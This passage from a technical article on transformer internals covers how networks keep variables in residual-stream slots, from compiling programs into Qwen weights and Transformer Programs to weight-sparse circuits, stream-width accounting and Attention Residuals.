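starting from zero error. If a is 1, as in a counter, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a = ½ it never exceeds 2δ. With a = 2, it grows exponentially. A network that reads a binary number digit by digit doubles its running total each time, so an error of 0.0003 per digit becomes about 0.6 after 11 digits. The total may then round to the wrong whole number.

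Values from a fixed set allow the network to remove errors before they grow. For a bit that should be 0 or 1, two hidden units can compute

$$r(x) = \max(0,\; 2x - \tfrac12) - \max(0,\; 2x - \tfrac32)$$

which is exactly 0 for any x up to ¼ and exactly 1 for any x from ¾ upwards. Writing r(x) − x to the slot restores the bit. If the network does this in every round, errors below ¼ never carry over to the next. A slot that can hold any real number has no such margin.

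Nearby numbers in the φ code are especially hard to tell apart in attention. The dot product of two codes is 1 if the numbers are equal, but for 99 and 100 it is only about 5 billionths less than 1. A softmax would need scores in the billions to distinguish them, so Merrill and Sabharwal, and Li and colleagues in their fixed-width versions, use an idealised attention that gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions.

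Brösamle avoids rounding errors by using only whole numbers. Every intermediate value, including every partial sum, is an integer with absolute value at most 2w + 3 or 11, whichever is greater, so the limit for 64-bit words is 131. Low-precision formats are exact in that range. For example, bfloat16 represents every integer from −256 to 256 exactly, but not 257, so a counter that adds 1 at a time would get stuck at 256.

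### Adding a machine to an existing language model

The exact range of bfloat16 matters to a group of projects that compile programs into the weights of ready-made language models. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes several that use Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Qwenputer adds layers that work as a 32-bit processor to the 4-billion-parameter version, and QwenPU extends the processor with a unit for vector arithmetic. This processor can run a small story-writing network as an ordinary program, but needs about 25,000 host-model tokens per character of the story.

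Chawla and Dhiman instead directly compile a story-writing network, which they trained to predict the next character and which has 5.7 million non-zero weights. Each of its hidden neurons outputs 1 if a sum of integers reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units in an MLP layer of the host compute this exactly, as long as the integers stay within the bfloat16 range. The compiled network takes up 40 layers, placed before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and produces one character per host token. In the tested runs, it generated the same characters as a separate integer implementation. The restrictions on its arithmetic made its predictions worse. It needed 1.145 bits per character on unseen stories, against 0.894 for the network that runs on QwenPU's processor.

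To make room, Chawla and Dhiman widen the stream and pad Qwen's matrices with zeros, so that Qwen's layers neither read nor write the new dimensions. On ordinary text, all the new layers output exactly zero. If normalization divides by the root mean square of the entries, the additional zeros change the result only by a constant factor, which they correct by rescaling Qwen's normalization weights. On tokens that represent story characters, a flag in the stream stops Qwen's own layers from adding anything.

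The padding also enlarges Qwen's own matrices, so every extra dimension uses memory throughout the model. In an earlier version, each hidden neuron's output had an entry in the stream until the next layer read it. Chawla and Dhiman now fold each neuron's outgoing weights into the output matrix of the MLP layer that computes it, so the layer writes partial sums for the next set of neurons and 6,400 intermediate values never enter the stream. They also build the codes for memory lookups only just before a head reads them. These changes reduced the stream from 6,912 to 5,632 dimensions and the model file from 22 to 18.1 gigabytes.

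This network also keeps its longer-term memory outside the residual stream, in the recurrent state that some of Qwen's layer types pass from token to token. That state holds eight tables of 2,048 entries each, which record the character that last followed a given context. Because the keys are one-hot and the write strength is 1, a new entry completely replaces the old one.

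## Training transformers whose variables stay in separate slots

A builder can also fix only the slots and train the layers that use them. The disentangled transformer is built this way, but each of its heads copies the whole stream, and its softmax attention blends the values it copies. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) impose stricter rules so that a trained network, which they call a Transformer Program, translates directly into a Python program.

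### Gates, matching rules and new addresses

In the basic version, every variable has the same number of possible values, k, and takes up one block of k dimensions as a one-hot code. When the stream x contains m variables, it consists of m such blocks. A head doesn't have free query, key and value matrices. Each of the three has a gate π instead, a one-hot vector with m entries that picks out one block:

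$$W = \begin{bmatrix} \pi_1 I_k & \pi_2 I_k & \cdots & \pi_m I_k \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W x = \sum_{a=1}^{m} \pi_a\, x^{(a)}$$

With π = (0, 1, 0), the head reads exactly the second variable. A matching rule then compares the query code q with the key code k through a table P of zeros and ones:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\top} P\, k_j$$

Each row of P has exactly one 1, so each query value matches a single key value, whereas a row in Tracr's tables can have any number of 1s. A head can test whether two values are equal, or whether one position comes right after another, but it can't select all smaller numbers, as Tracr's sorting program does. Friedman and colleagues tried tables with several 1s per row and got similar accuracy, but the resulting programs were harder to understand.

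Attention is hard, so each position attends to exactly one other. If several keys match, the head attends to the nearest, and if none match, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. The head therefore always outputs a copy of a single one-hot code, and later layers never receive an average such as (½, ½, 0).

Every head writes its result to a new block, which the network appends to the stream. The stream starts with two variables, the token and the position. Each of the L layers has H heads, and each head adds one block of k dimensions, so the final width is

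$$d = 2k + L \times H \times k = (2 + L \times H) \times k$$

With three layers of eight heads, the total is 26k dimensions. A disentangled transformer of the same shape, starting from the same two codes, would end up with 9³ × 2k = 1,458k dimensions.

Friedman and colleagues also add two kinds of module that the formula leaves out. A numerical head counts matching positions and appends the count as a single number. An MLP works as a lookup table on two variables, as in Tracr, and appends the result as another block of k dimensions.

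### Making the choices trainable

Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the loss, but a gate that switches from one variable to another jumps. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability distribution over the choices. Each gate has one adjustable number φ per variable. At every training step, the network adds random noise g to each of these numbers (drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name, Gumbel-softmax) and uses

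$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{(\varphi_a + g_a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{(\varphi_b + g_b)/\tau}}$$

as its gate. The rows of the matching table and the attention weights get the same treatment. The temperature τ controls how close the gate is to a real choice. Suppose the noisy numbers for the token and the position are 2 and 1. At τ = 3, the head reads a blend of about 58% token and 42% position. At τ = 0.01, it reads the token and practically nothing else. Training starts at 3 and lowers the temperature by a constant factor at every step until it reaches 0.01. Afterwards, the experimenters set each gate to its most probable choice and print the result as code.

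### An induction head as a program

One of their tasks uses sequences of alternating letters and numbers, such as `a1b2b2a`. For each letter, the network should output the number that followed the letter's earlier occurrence, or "unknown" if there was none. The network has two layers with one head each and k = 10, so its stream ends up (2 + 2 × 1) × 10 = 40 dimensions wide. It answered every held-out test sequence correctly. The learned program, condensed and with simpler names, is:

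```
def one_back(query, key):
    return key == query - 1

def same_letter(query, key):
    if query in {"a", "b", "c", "d"}:
        return key == query
    return key == PADDING

previous = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, one_back), tokens)
answer   = aggregate(select_closest(previous, tokens, same_letter), tokens)
```

The arguments of `select_closest` are the keys, the queries and the matching rule. On `a1b2b2a`, the stream's four variables end up as follows:

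| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `previous` | – | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| `answer` | – | BOS | BOS | BOS | BOS | 2 | BOS | 1 |

At position 7, the query is "a". It matches only position 2, where the first head stored "a", so the second head copies the 1. The thirteen-dimensional induction head uses the same algorithm.

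The original code lists the first rule position by position, and it mistakenly has the last possible position, 9, attend to position 0 instead of 8. The condensed version leaves out this small flaw, which is harmless because there is no later position to look up the wrong value.

### Results against standard transformers

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven tasks from the paper that introduced RASP, with inputs of up to 8 tokens (16 for the two bracket tasks). Five of the programs got more than 99% of output tokens right. The program trained to count how many different letters share a letter's frequency got 98.4% right, and the one trained to rank letters by frequency got 75.7%.

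In the paper's own comparison, standard transformers did better than the programs on most of these tasks, although the abstract describes the programs as on par with standard transformers of comparable size. The exceptions were tasks involving histograms, where the programs' built-in counting heads probably help. Raising both the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16 widened the gap to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case.

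The programs did better on natural language. A one-hot slot for a vocabulary of 10,000 words would be very wide, so the network learns to describe each word by several variables, for example four with 32 values each. The best program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when tagging names of people, places and organisations in news articles. A standard transformer scored 70.5, and always choosing a word's most common tag scored 66.2. On four text classification tasks, the two architectures scored within three points of each other. Three of those tasks give only weak evidence about the architecture, because a model that ignores word order came within about two points of both.

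The learned programs are often longer than necessary. A person can write a program for sorting or reversal with two layers and one head per layer, but the best learned ones used three layers with eight heads. Part of a learned sorting program looks for a 1 when filling an early position and a 4 when filling a later one, a rule of thumb about where those numbers tend to end up. The learned reversal program was 1,893 lines long, or 713 after automatic clean-up.

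To find out why training misses the short solutions, Friedman and colleagues set some parts of a two-layer network by hand to the known solution for reversal and trained the rest from random initialization. When they trained every part, accuracy was about 24%. With all the gates and matching rules set by hand, two of three runs reached 99.9%. Accuracy stayed near 95% when only the MLP's gates started random, but was at most 20% with random gates in the second attention layer. The architecture could represent the solution, but training had trouble finding the right attention pattern.

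### Whole answers instead of single tokens

In October, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) re-examined Transformer Programs much more thoroughly in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained 2,160 models, using five random seeds for each of 48 combinations of layers, heads and MLPs on each of nine tasks. The tasks were the earlier seven and two versions of addition introduced in a reproduction by Oosterlaar and colleagues. In the version with hints, a letter marks the place of each digit.

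Earlier work measured the percentage of output tokens that were correct. Lee and colleagues also measured the percentage of answers in which every token was correct. The first two columns of numbers in the table give results for the best model on each task, and the last two give the best result after Lee and colleagues also varied the training data and settings.

| Task | Tokens correct (%) | Whole answers correct (%) | Whole answers after changes (%) | Wrong answer still found? |
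|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram (how often each value occurs) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | no |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | no |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | yes |
| Double histogram (values with equal counts) | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | no |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | yes |
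| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | yes |

The best addition program got three quarters of the tokens right but fewer than 3% of the sums. Three of the five addition seeds got no sums right. The improvements came mostly from training on a different mix of examples, sometimes with larger models, so they can't be credited to any one change. For frequency ranking, the test set also changed, and the 57.60% is for the soft model rather than the extracted program.

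A soft model, whose gates still blend several variables, can be much more accurate than the program extracted from it. In one addition run, the soft model answered 90.50% of test sequences correctly after 71 rounds of training, while the program extracted from the same checkpoint got all the digits right on 14.16% of sums. The program scored lower even though its scoring rule was more lenient, ignoring unused output positions. Accuracy probably dropped because later layers had come to rely on the blends. If a head reads a blend of 58% one variable and 42% another, both reach the next layer, and rounding the gate removes one of them.

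Lowering the temperature during training is supposed to let the network adapt to this, but the same run finished at 56.12% after 500 rounds. On the double histogram task, all five seeds exceeded 99.89% while soft, but their final programs scored 32.0%, 92.1%, 77.3%, 96.9% and 100%.

### What the extracted code shows

One histogram program answered every sequence in its test sample correctly. Lee and colleagues then found an input on which it fails, using a solver, a program that searches for inputs that break a stated rule. Given seven 4s, the program should output 7 at every position, but it outputs 6. In the code, a counting head selects every position that holds a 4 and adds up the matches, so the stream does contain a 7. However, the output layer only has labels for 1 to 6, the answers that occurred in training.

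The missing label doesn't explain every failure. A second model with the same configuration failed on 42 inputs, and in 36 of them the most frequent value occurred six times, a count that had a label. Lee and colleagues retrained the network with five seeds and many more examples of high counts. They then tested each model on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and all five models answered every one correctly. This check used the networks with their gates rounded, not the extracted Python code, and it doesn't cover longer sequences.

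Sorting was harder to repair. Only one of five seeds passed a similar check on 19,530 inputs, and that result came out of about 30 exploratory training runs. Exhaustive checks are also limited to small inputs. For the double histogram, the solver needed about 100 minutes for sequences of six values and didn't finish within eight hours for sequences of seven. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 sequences of seven.

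Separate slots make it possible to see what each variable holds, but that isn't always enough to understand the program. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the frequency ranking program should output 4, 3, 1 but outputs 4, 4, 1. At the second output position, one head correctly counts four 4s. The output layer multiplies each variable by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for each answer:

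| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other variables | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count is correct, but its weights lead to the wrong answer. The program has 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors like this one but did not work out the full ranking algorithm.

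### Many layers or large tables

Some tasks need many layers even when the program is correct. Lee and colleagues measured this by writing correct programs by hand, and addition was one such task. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more produces a carry, a column that adds up to 8 or less stops one, and a column that adds up to exactly 9 passes on any carry from its right. In 456 + 544, the last column produces a carry that travels through two columns of 9 to give 1,000. The hand-written program moves the carry one column further in each layer, so it needs n + 2 layers to add n-digit numbers.

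The hand-written program for frequency ranking uses only two layers, but it needs a huge lookup table. Ties go to the value that appears first, and a matching rule can't directly test whether one position precedes another. So the program gathers each value's count and first position and looks up the answer for the whole combination. For sequences of length N with V possible values, the table has roughly Nⱽ entries. With six values, that is about 260,000 entries at length 8 and 17 million at length 16. Lee and colleagues do not claim that either program is the most efficient possible.

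### Slots that hold one number

One-hot slots suit letters and small whole numbers but not quantities such as speed. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, January 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, a variant in which every variable is a single number. Each head and each small MLP appends one number to the stream, so a module adds one dimension instead of k. With one input variable and two layers, each with three heads and three MLPs, the final width is 1 + 2 × (3 + 3) = 13.

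Gates determine which numbers a module reads, and training sharpens them gradually, much as in Transformer Programs. The dot product of two single numbers can't test whether they match, so a head first turns its query and its key into longer vectors. It then copies the number at one position unchanged. Each MLP reads only two numbers, which keeps its function simple enough for symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues test whether each head's attention pattern fits a simple description, such as "the token one place back" or "the largest of the last z values".

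For example, they trained a network to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted program has two heads that both copy the previous bit, a redundancy that does no harm, and one MLP. After simplification it reads

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t\,x_{t-1}$$

which gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for different bits and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two 1s.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Accuracy was lower on adding binary numbers (0.99), checking brackets (0.98), a division task (0.67) and a task based on motion in a magnetic field (0.02). MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, was perfectly accurate on 21 of the same tasks. MIPS can't handle five further tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average or a damped oscillation, on which the Discrete Transformer's errors were below 0.01.

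These tests are easier than they may look, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express, and the sequences had only ten entries. They also note that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers for longer sequences, since each head fetches one number and each MLP combines two.

### Forcing most weights to zero

All these networks have a fixed address for each variable. A less strict approach keeps the ordinary additive stream and limits the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI. To force most of the weights to zero, they zeroed all but the largest entries of each matrix after every training step, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

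Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates of the stream), which discourages spreading a variable across many of them, although nothing assigns variables to particular channels. The constraint also prevents the stream from being rotated freely, since a rotation would turn sparse matrices into dense ones.

To measure how separate the computations are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that still performs well when every other component is frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections in sparse models as in dense models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

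The cleanest circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It works much like a hand-built lookup:

1. The first MLP layer writes to two channels at the opening quotation mark. Channel 985 is positive for both types of mark, and channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, a head at the end of the string uses the first of these channels as its key and the second as its value. It finds the opening mark and copies its type.

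The components involved have 41 connections to the network, of which this circuit uses 9.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. A head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the result to channel 1249. The channel therefore holds a count divided by the length of the text, a form that hand-made constructions often use. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also misled dense models of similar ability.

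A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the name `current` to the token that holds the value, and a later head uses the name as a key to find that token. This is the same two-head lookup as in the program with `k = 2` and `j = k`, but here the model learned it during training.

The channels aren't as clean as the slots in a Transformer Program. Some components in the quotation-mark circuit respond to other things elsewhere in Python code. In harder tasks, Gao and colleagues often found a concept spread across several components that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. The six channels of the nesting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They also chose the three circuits for close study because the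 circuits looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in a dense comparison model.

However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, so they also trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its stream and that of an existing dense model. Changing the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, and translating the change, made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect. Both experiments are preliminary. They show that a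 direction in the dense model's stream influences the choice of mark, but not that the stream holds the type of mark in a separate slot.

At a fixed width, fewer non-zero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the stream while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same gave smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

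## How much width separate slots need

Widening the stream made the circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models smaller and improved the models' predictions. But each extra dimension adds a row or a column to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. A program needs fewer dimensions if its layers clear old variables and if it encodes each variable compactly.

### Summed width and live width

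Suppose variable v has a slot of b_v dimensions. If no layer ever frees a slot, the stream needs room for all of them:

$$d_{\text{sum}} = \sum_v b_v$$

Tracr works this way, and so does the hand-built addition network in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024). The network's embedding leaves several named dimensions empty. The first attention layer fills PRE_SUM and PRE_CARRY, and the feed-forward layer after it fills others.

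If layers clear variables that are no longer needed, new variables can move into the same dimensions. A variable is live after layer ℓ if it is already in the stream and some later layer, or the output matrix, still has to read it. The stream then needs only enough room for the most crowded moment:

$$d_{\text{live}} = \max_{\ell} \sum_{v \text{ live after } \ell} b_v$$

Compilers for ordinary programs solve the same problem when they allocate registers. A processor has few registers, so the compiler lets two variables share one if they are never live at the same time. The problem is a little easier in a residual stream because a slot can use any free coordinates, adjacent or not.

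In `frac_prevs`, Tracr reserves 14 dimensions from start to finish. The live dimensions are:

| After | position | token | `one` | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5 | 6 | 1 | – | – | 12 |
| Attention 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | – | – | 12 |
| MLP 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 8 |
| Attention 2 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| MLP 2 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |

After MLP layer 1, the only token dimension that a later layer reads is the one for BOS. Clearing the unused token dimensions would lower the peak width by two, to 12. The layer that computes `is_x` can do this because it has one hidden unit per token, and an output weight of −1 lets each unit erase the token code that activated it. The two computed variables can then use the dimensions that held the codes for "a" and "b". Clearing can't save more because the embedding fills 12 dimensions before any layer runs.

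The savings are larger when variables die early, as in this invented program:

```
a = f(tokens)
b = previous(a)
c = g(a, b)
d = previous(c)
e = h(c, d)
```

Here `previous` is a head that copies a variable from the position before, and position 0 copies its own. Suppose there are eight tokens and eight positions, and every variable has eight possible values in a one-hot code. The seven slots (tokens, position and `a` to `e`) add up to 56 dimensions, but far fewer are live at any one time:

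| After | Live variables | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | tokens, position | 16 |
| MLP 1 | position, `a` | 16 |
| Attention 2 | position, `a`, `b` | 24 |
| MLP 2 | position, `c` | 16 |
| Attention 3 | `c`, `d` | 16 |
| MLP 3 | `e` | 8 |

Three blocks of eight dimensions are enough. One holds the position, one holds the tokens and then `a`, `c` and `e`, and one holds `b` and then `d`. Each further round of `previous` and a lookup adds 16 dimensions to the sum and none to the peak. After ten rounds, the sum would be 184 and the peak would still be 24.

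### What clearing costs

This program needs no additional layers or neurons to clear `a` and `b`. The MLP layer that computes `c` already has a hidden unit for each of the 64 pairs of values, and exactly one of them is active. Two more non-zero output weights per unit erase the old codes of `a` and `b`.

When no lookup reads the variable at the right time, clearing its slot takes one extra MLP hidden unit for each dimension of a one-hot slot, or two for a slot that can hold any number. If the last layer to read a variable is an attention layer, the MLP layer after it usually clears the slot, so the slot stays occupied for one layer longer. This adds no depth, but it can raise the peak width. With layer normalization, a reset like Merrill and Sabharwal's takes as many units as computing the variable did.

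The order of the layers also matters, because a variable that the network computes early and uses late occupies a slot in between. Lindner and colleagues suggest that assigning layers with a constraint solver instead of Tracr's heuristics would make better use of the stream.

### Shorter codes

The second way to save width is to encode each variable in fewer dimensions. The table compares the three codes for a variable with k values, with k = 32 as the example:

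| | One-hot | Binary (±1) | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | k | log₂ k, rounded up | 1 |
| Dimensions for 32 values | 32 | 5 | 1 |
| Hidden units for an arbitrary function of 32 values | 32 | 32 | up to 62 |
| Distance between allowed values of one entry, if no entry is larger than 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/31 |
| Equality test in attention | direct | direct | needs the square too |

A shorter code doesn't reduce the number of units an arbitrary lookup needs. A binary code still needs one unit for each value, and each unit has to check five bits instead of one. If the value is stored as a single number, Tracr's step functions use two units per step, and a lookup can need a step in each of the 31 gaps between values, for up to 62 units.

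For particular functions, however, the short codes can require much less computation. Adding two non-negative numbers takes one hidden unit if each is stored in a single dimension, since the sum is max(0, p + q). A one-hot lookup table for the same sum needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 units. In a binary code, the lowest bit already shows whether a number is odd, so the network doesn't have to compute it.

The single-number code requires the most precision. With 10,000 values between 0 and 1, neighbouring values are only 0.0001 apart. Storing whole numbers instead doesn't help in a low-precision format, since neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 10,000 are 64 apart. In the one-hot and binary codes, the gap between the numbers an entry can hold stays the same however many values the variable has.

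Attention works better with one-hot codes than with binary codes. A head that compares two one-hot slots can use any 32 × 32 table of scores. With five-bit codes, the block that compares them is 5 × 5, so 25 numbers determine all 1,024 scores. This is enough for equality, where a match scores 5 and anything else at most 3, but not for "at or before", the condition in `frac_prevs`. Even a `previous` head needs extra dimensions, because a matrix can turn the one-hot code for position i into the code for i − 1 but can't do this for binary codes. The embedding would have to supply the binary codes for both i and i − 1, which takes six dimensions for eight positions instead of three.

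A head can test whether two single numbers are equal if the key contains both the number k and its square. The score 2qk − k² is largest when k equals the query q. For q = 31, the matching key scores 961 and the key 30 scores 960. Both round to 960 in bfloat16, so the head gives the two keys equal weight.

A builder can also store a variable in a short code and expand it to a one-hot code just before a head reads it, as Chawla and Dhiman do for memory lookups. For 32 values, this takes 32 hidden units and 32 temporary dimensions, and the next MLP layer can clear those dimensions. Friedman and colleagues' word codes are a compromise between one-hot and binary. Four variables with 32 values each take 128 dimensions and can together distinguish about a million words.

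### Growth with depth

How fast the summed width grows also depends on how much each head writes. Take a network with four layers of four heads, two input variables with 32 values each, one-hot codes and no MLP layers. In a Transformer Program, every head adds one new variable. In a disentangled transformer, every head copies the whole state:

| After layer | One new variable per head | Copy of the whole state per head |
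|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 192 | 320 |
| 2 | 320 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 448 | 8,000 |
| 4 | (2 + 16) × 32 = 576 | 625 × 64 = 40,000 |

Each added layer widens the first network by 128 dimensions and multiplies the width of the second by five. A fifth layer would bring them to 704 and 200,000 dimensions.

The difference comes from heads copying what earlier heads have already copied. The 40,000 dimensions hold 625 copies of the two input codes, one for each route through the layers. One copy passed through no heads, 16 passed through one, 96 through two, 256 through three and 256 through four. Most algorithms need only a few of these copies. The gates of a Transformer Program keep the unused ones out of the stream.

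Even so, 576 is the total width of all the slots, so it grows with the number of heads. Twelve layers of twelve heads would need (2 + 144) × 32 = 4,672 dimensions. If only the next layer ever read a head's result, the four-head network would have at most six live variables after any layer, which would take 192 dimensions however deep the network is.

### A hundred neurons per dimension

Trained transformers compute many more values than their streams have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together therefore have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

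This ratio overstates the number of slots required, because neurons don't each need their own slot. In Tracr's lookup table for `is_x`, six neurons produce one number, and Chawla and Dhiman's compiler keeps many intermediate values out of the stream. But each MLP layer can still write to every dimension of the stream, so in principle 25 layers could fill 25 streams of the same width.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that the layers must communicate in superposition, in directions that are not at right angles. They also found that in wide models the token embeddings and the output matrix mostly use a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves room for other layers. They suspect that some trained layers clear the stream, because some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and write back the negative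 of what they read. As they note, such components may delete information only under certain conditions, so this is weak evidence that trained models reuse their dimensions in general.

### A stream that is wider than its readers

In an ordinary transformer, a wider stream means larger matrices. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, remove this link. At each position, their model keeps a matrix M with D_k rows and D_v columns instead of a vector. To write a vector x of length D_v, a head uses a learned key w, and to read, it uses another key r:

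$$M \leftarrow M + w\,x^{\top}, \qquad \text{read}(M) = r^{\top} M$$

If w and r are one-hot codes for the same row, the head stores x in that row and reads back exactly that row, as with a slot. Trained keys can be any vectors, so a read may also mix several rows.

Each key has only one weight per row, so it is much smaller than the matrix it replaces. In a model the size of GPT-2 medium, whose stream has 1,024 dimensions, a head's input matrix has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 weights. If the stream is instead a 64 × 64 residual matrix, which holds four times as many numbers, the corresponding key has 64 weights. The MLP layers keep their ordinary matrices. Each one uses keys to collect 16 vectors from the residual matrix, joins them into an input of 1,024 numbers, and writes 16 vectors back. Its input is therefore no larger than before, although the stream now holds 4,096 numbers.

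By Mak and Flanigan's formulas, doubling the stream of an ordinary transformer of this size doubles its parameters and adds about 94% to the computation per example. Doubling the residual matrix adds less than 1% to both, but it still increases the memory needed for saved activations during training.

To test whether the extra width itself helps, they trained six models that differed only in the size of the residual matrix, from 384 to 4,096 numbers. The loss on held-out text fell with every increase in size. The largest model needed 25% fewer training tokens than the 768-number model to reach the same loss. With streams of equal size, the new design did about as well as an ordinary transformer (a training loss of 3.42 against 3.43), so its advantage comes almost entirely from the larger stream.

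In Mak and Flanigan's largest comparison, the residual matrix model reached the ordinary transformer's best loss with 25% fewer parameters, 41% fewer tokens and 58% less computation. It still took 4% longer to get there, because each training step took 7.17 seconds instead of 4.06. When both models trained on all 6 billion tokens, the residual matrix model took 77% longer. (The paper reports 43%, the difference as a share of the longer time.) Mak and Flanigan expect better code to narrow the gap. The models had at most 405 million parameters, so it's not clear that a wider stream would help large models as much.

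The larger stream also has too few separate slots for everything the layers write. In the GPT-2 medium configuration, each of the 24 attention layers and 24 MLP layers writes 16 vectors, for a total of 768 before counting the embeddings. A matrix with 64 rows can keep at most 64 of them fully separate.

### Reading earlier layers individually

A different approach keeps the outputs of earlier layers apart instead of adding them. In *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), a report from the developers of Moonshot AI's Kimi models, every layer uses attention to decide how much to read from each earlier layer's output. If v₀ is the embedding and vᵢ is the output of layer i, the input to layer ℓ at a given position is

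$$h_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} \alpha_{i\ell}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\ell} = \frac{e^{w_\ell \cdot \text{norm}(v_i)}}{\sum_{j<\ell} e^{w_\ell \cdot \text{norm}(v_j)}}$$

Each layer has one learned query w_ℓ, and "norm" divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The weights here depend on the outputs, so they differ from token to token, whereas an ordinary stream weights every output equally.

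This makes a variable's source layer part of its address. Two layers can write to the same coordinates without erasing each other's results, since a later layer can give all its weight to one of the two outputs. But each weight applies to a complete output vector. A layer that needs variables from two earlier layers at once receives a weighted sum of both outputs, so those variables still need separate slots.

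The storage grows with depth, because the network has to keep every layer's output at each position. A cheaper version divides the layers into about eight blocks. Outputs within a block add up as usual, and later layers attend to the embedding, the sums of the finished blocks and the current block's partial sum. For a model with 128 layers and width d, the Kimi Team estimates how many numbers each layer reads and writes per token to manage the stream:

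| Design | Numbers read and written |
|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 3d |
| Attention over 8 blocks | 5.5d |
| Attention over all earlier outputs | 24d |
| Hyper-connections (four parallel streams with learned mixing) | 34d |

The team trained models of five sizes with each design. At the largest size, with 528 million active parameters, the validation loss was 1.719 for the ordinary stream, 1.693 with blocks and 1.692 with full attention. The team calculates from the fitted curves that the block version matches an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. Hyper-connections reached 1.694, but with much more memory traffic. The comparison probably favours the ordinary models slightly, because the team chose the training settings for them.

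The team then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The block version matched or beat the ordinary one on all 15 benchmarks. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4. The other gains were all below four points. The block version added less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to response time. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a larger model that also uses the block version.

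Most layers gave the most weight to the layer just before them, but the embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout. Access to distant layers seems to matter. A 16-block test model had a loss of 1.737 with full access, but 1.764 when layers could read only the embedding and the last eight outputs, which was hardly better than the ordinary model's 1.766.

The Kimi Team also let 16 groups of coordinates choose their layers separately. This made the block version slightly worse, and the team concluded that a layer's output is usually relevant as a whole. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, reach a different conclusion from models with 100 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Compared with an ordinary stream, a single query per layer lowered the validation loss by 0.060, 0.121 and 0.134 respectively, and eight groups lowered it by 0.061, 0.149 and 0.140. Sixteen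 groups were worse than one at all three sizes, which agrees with the Kimi Team's result.

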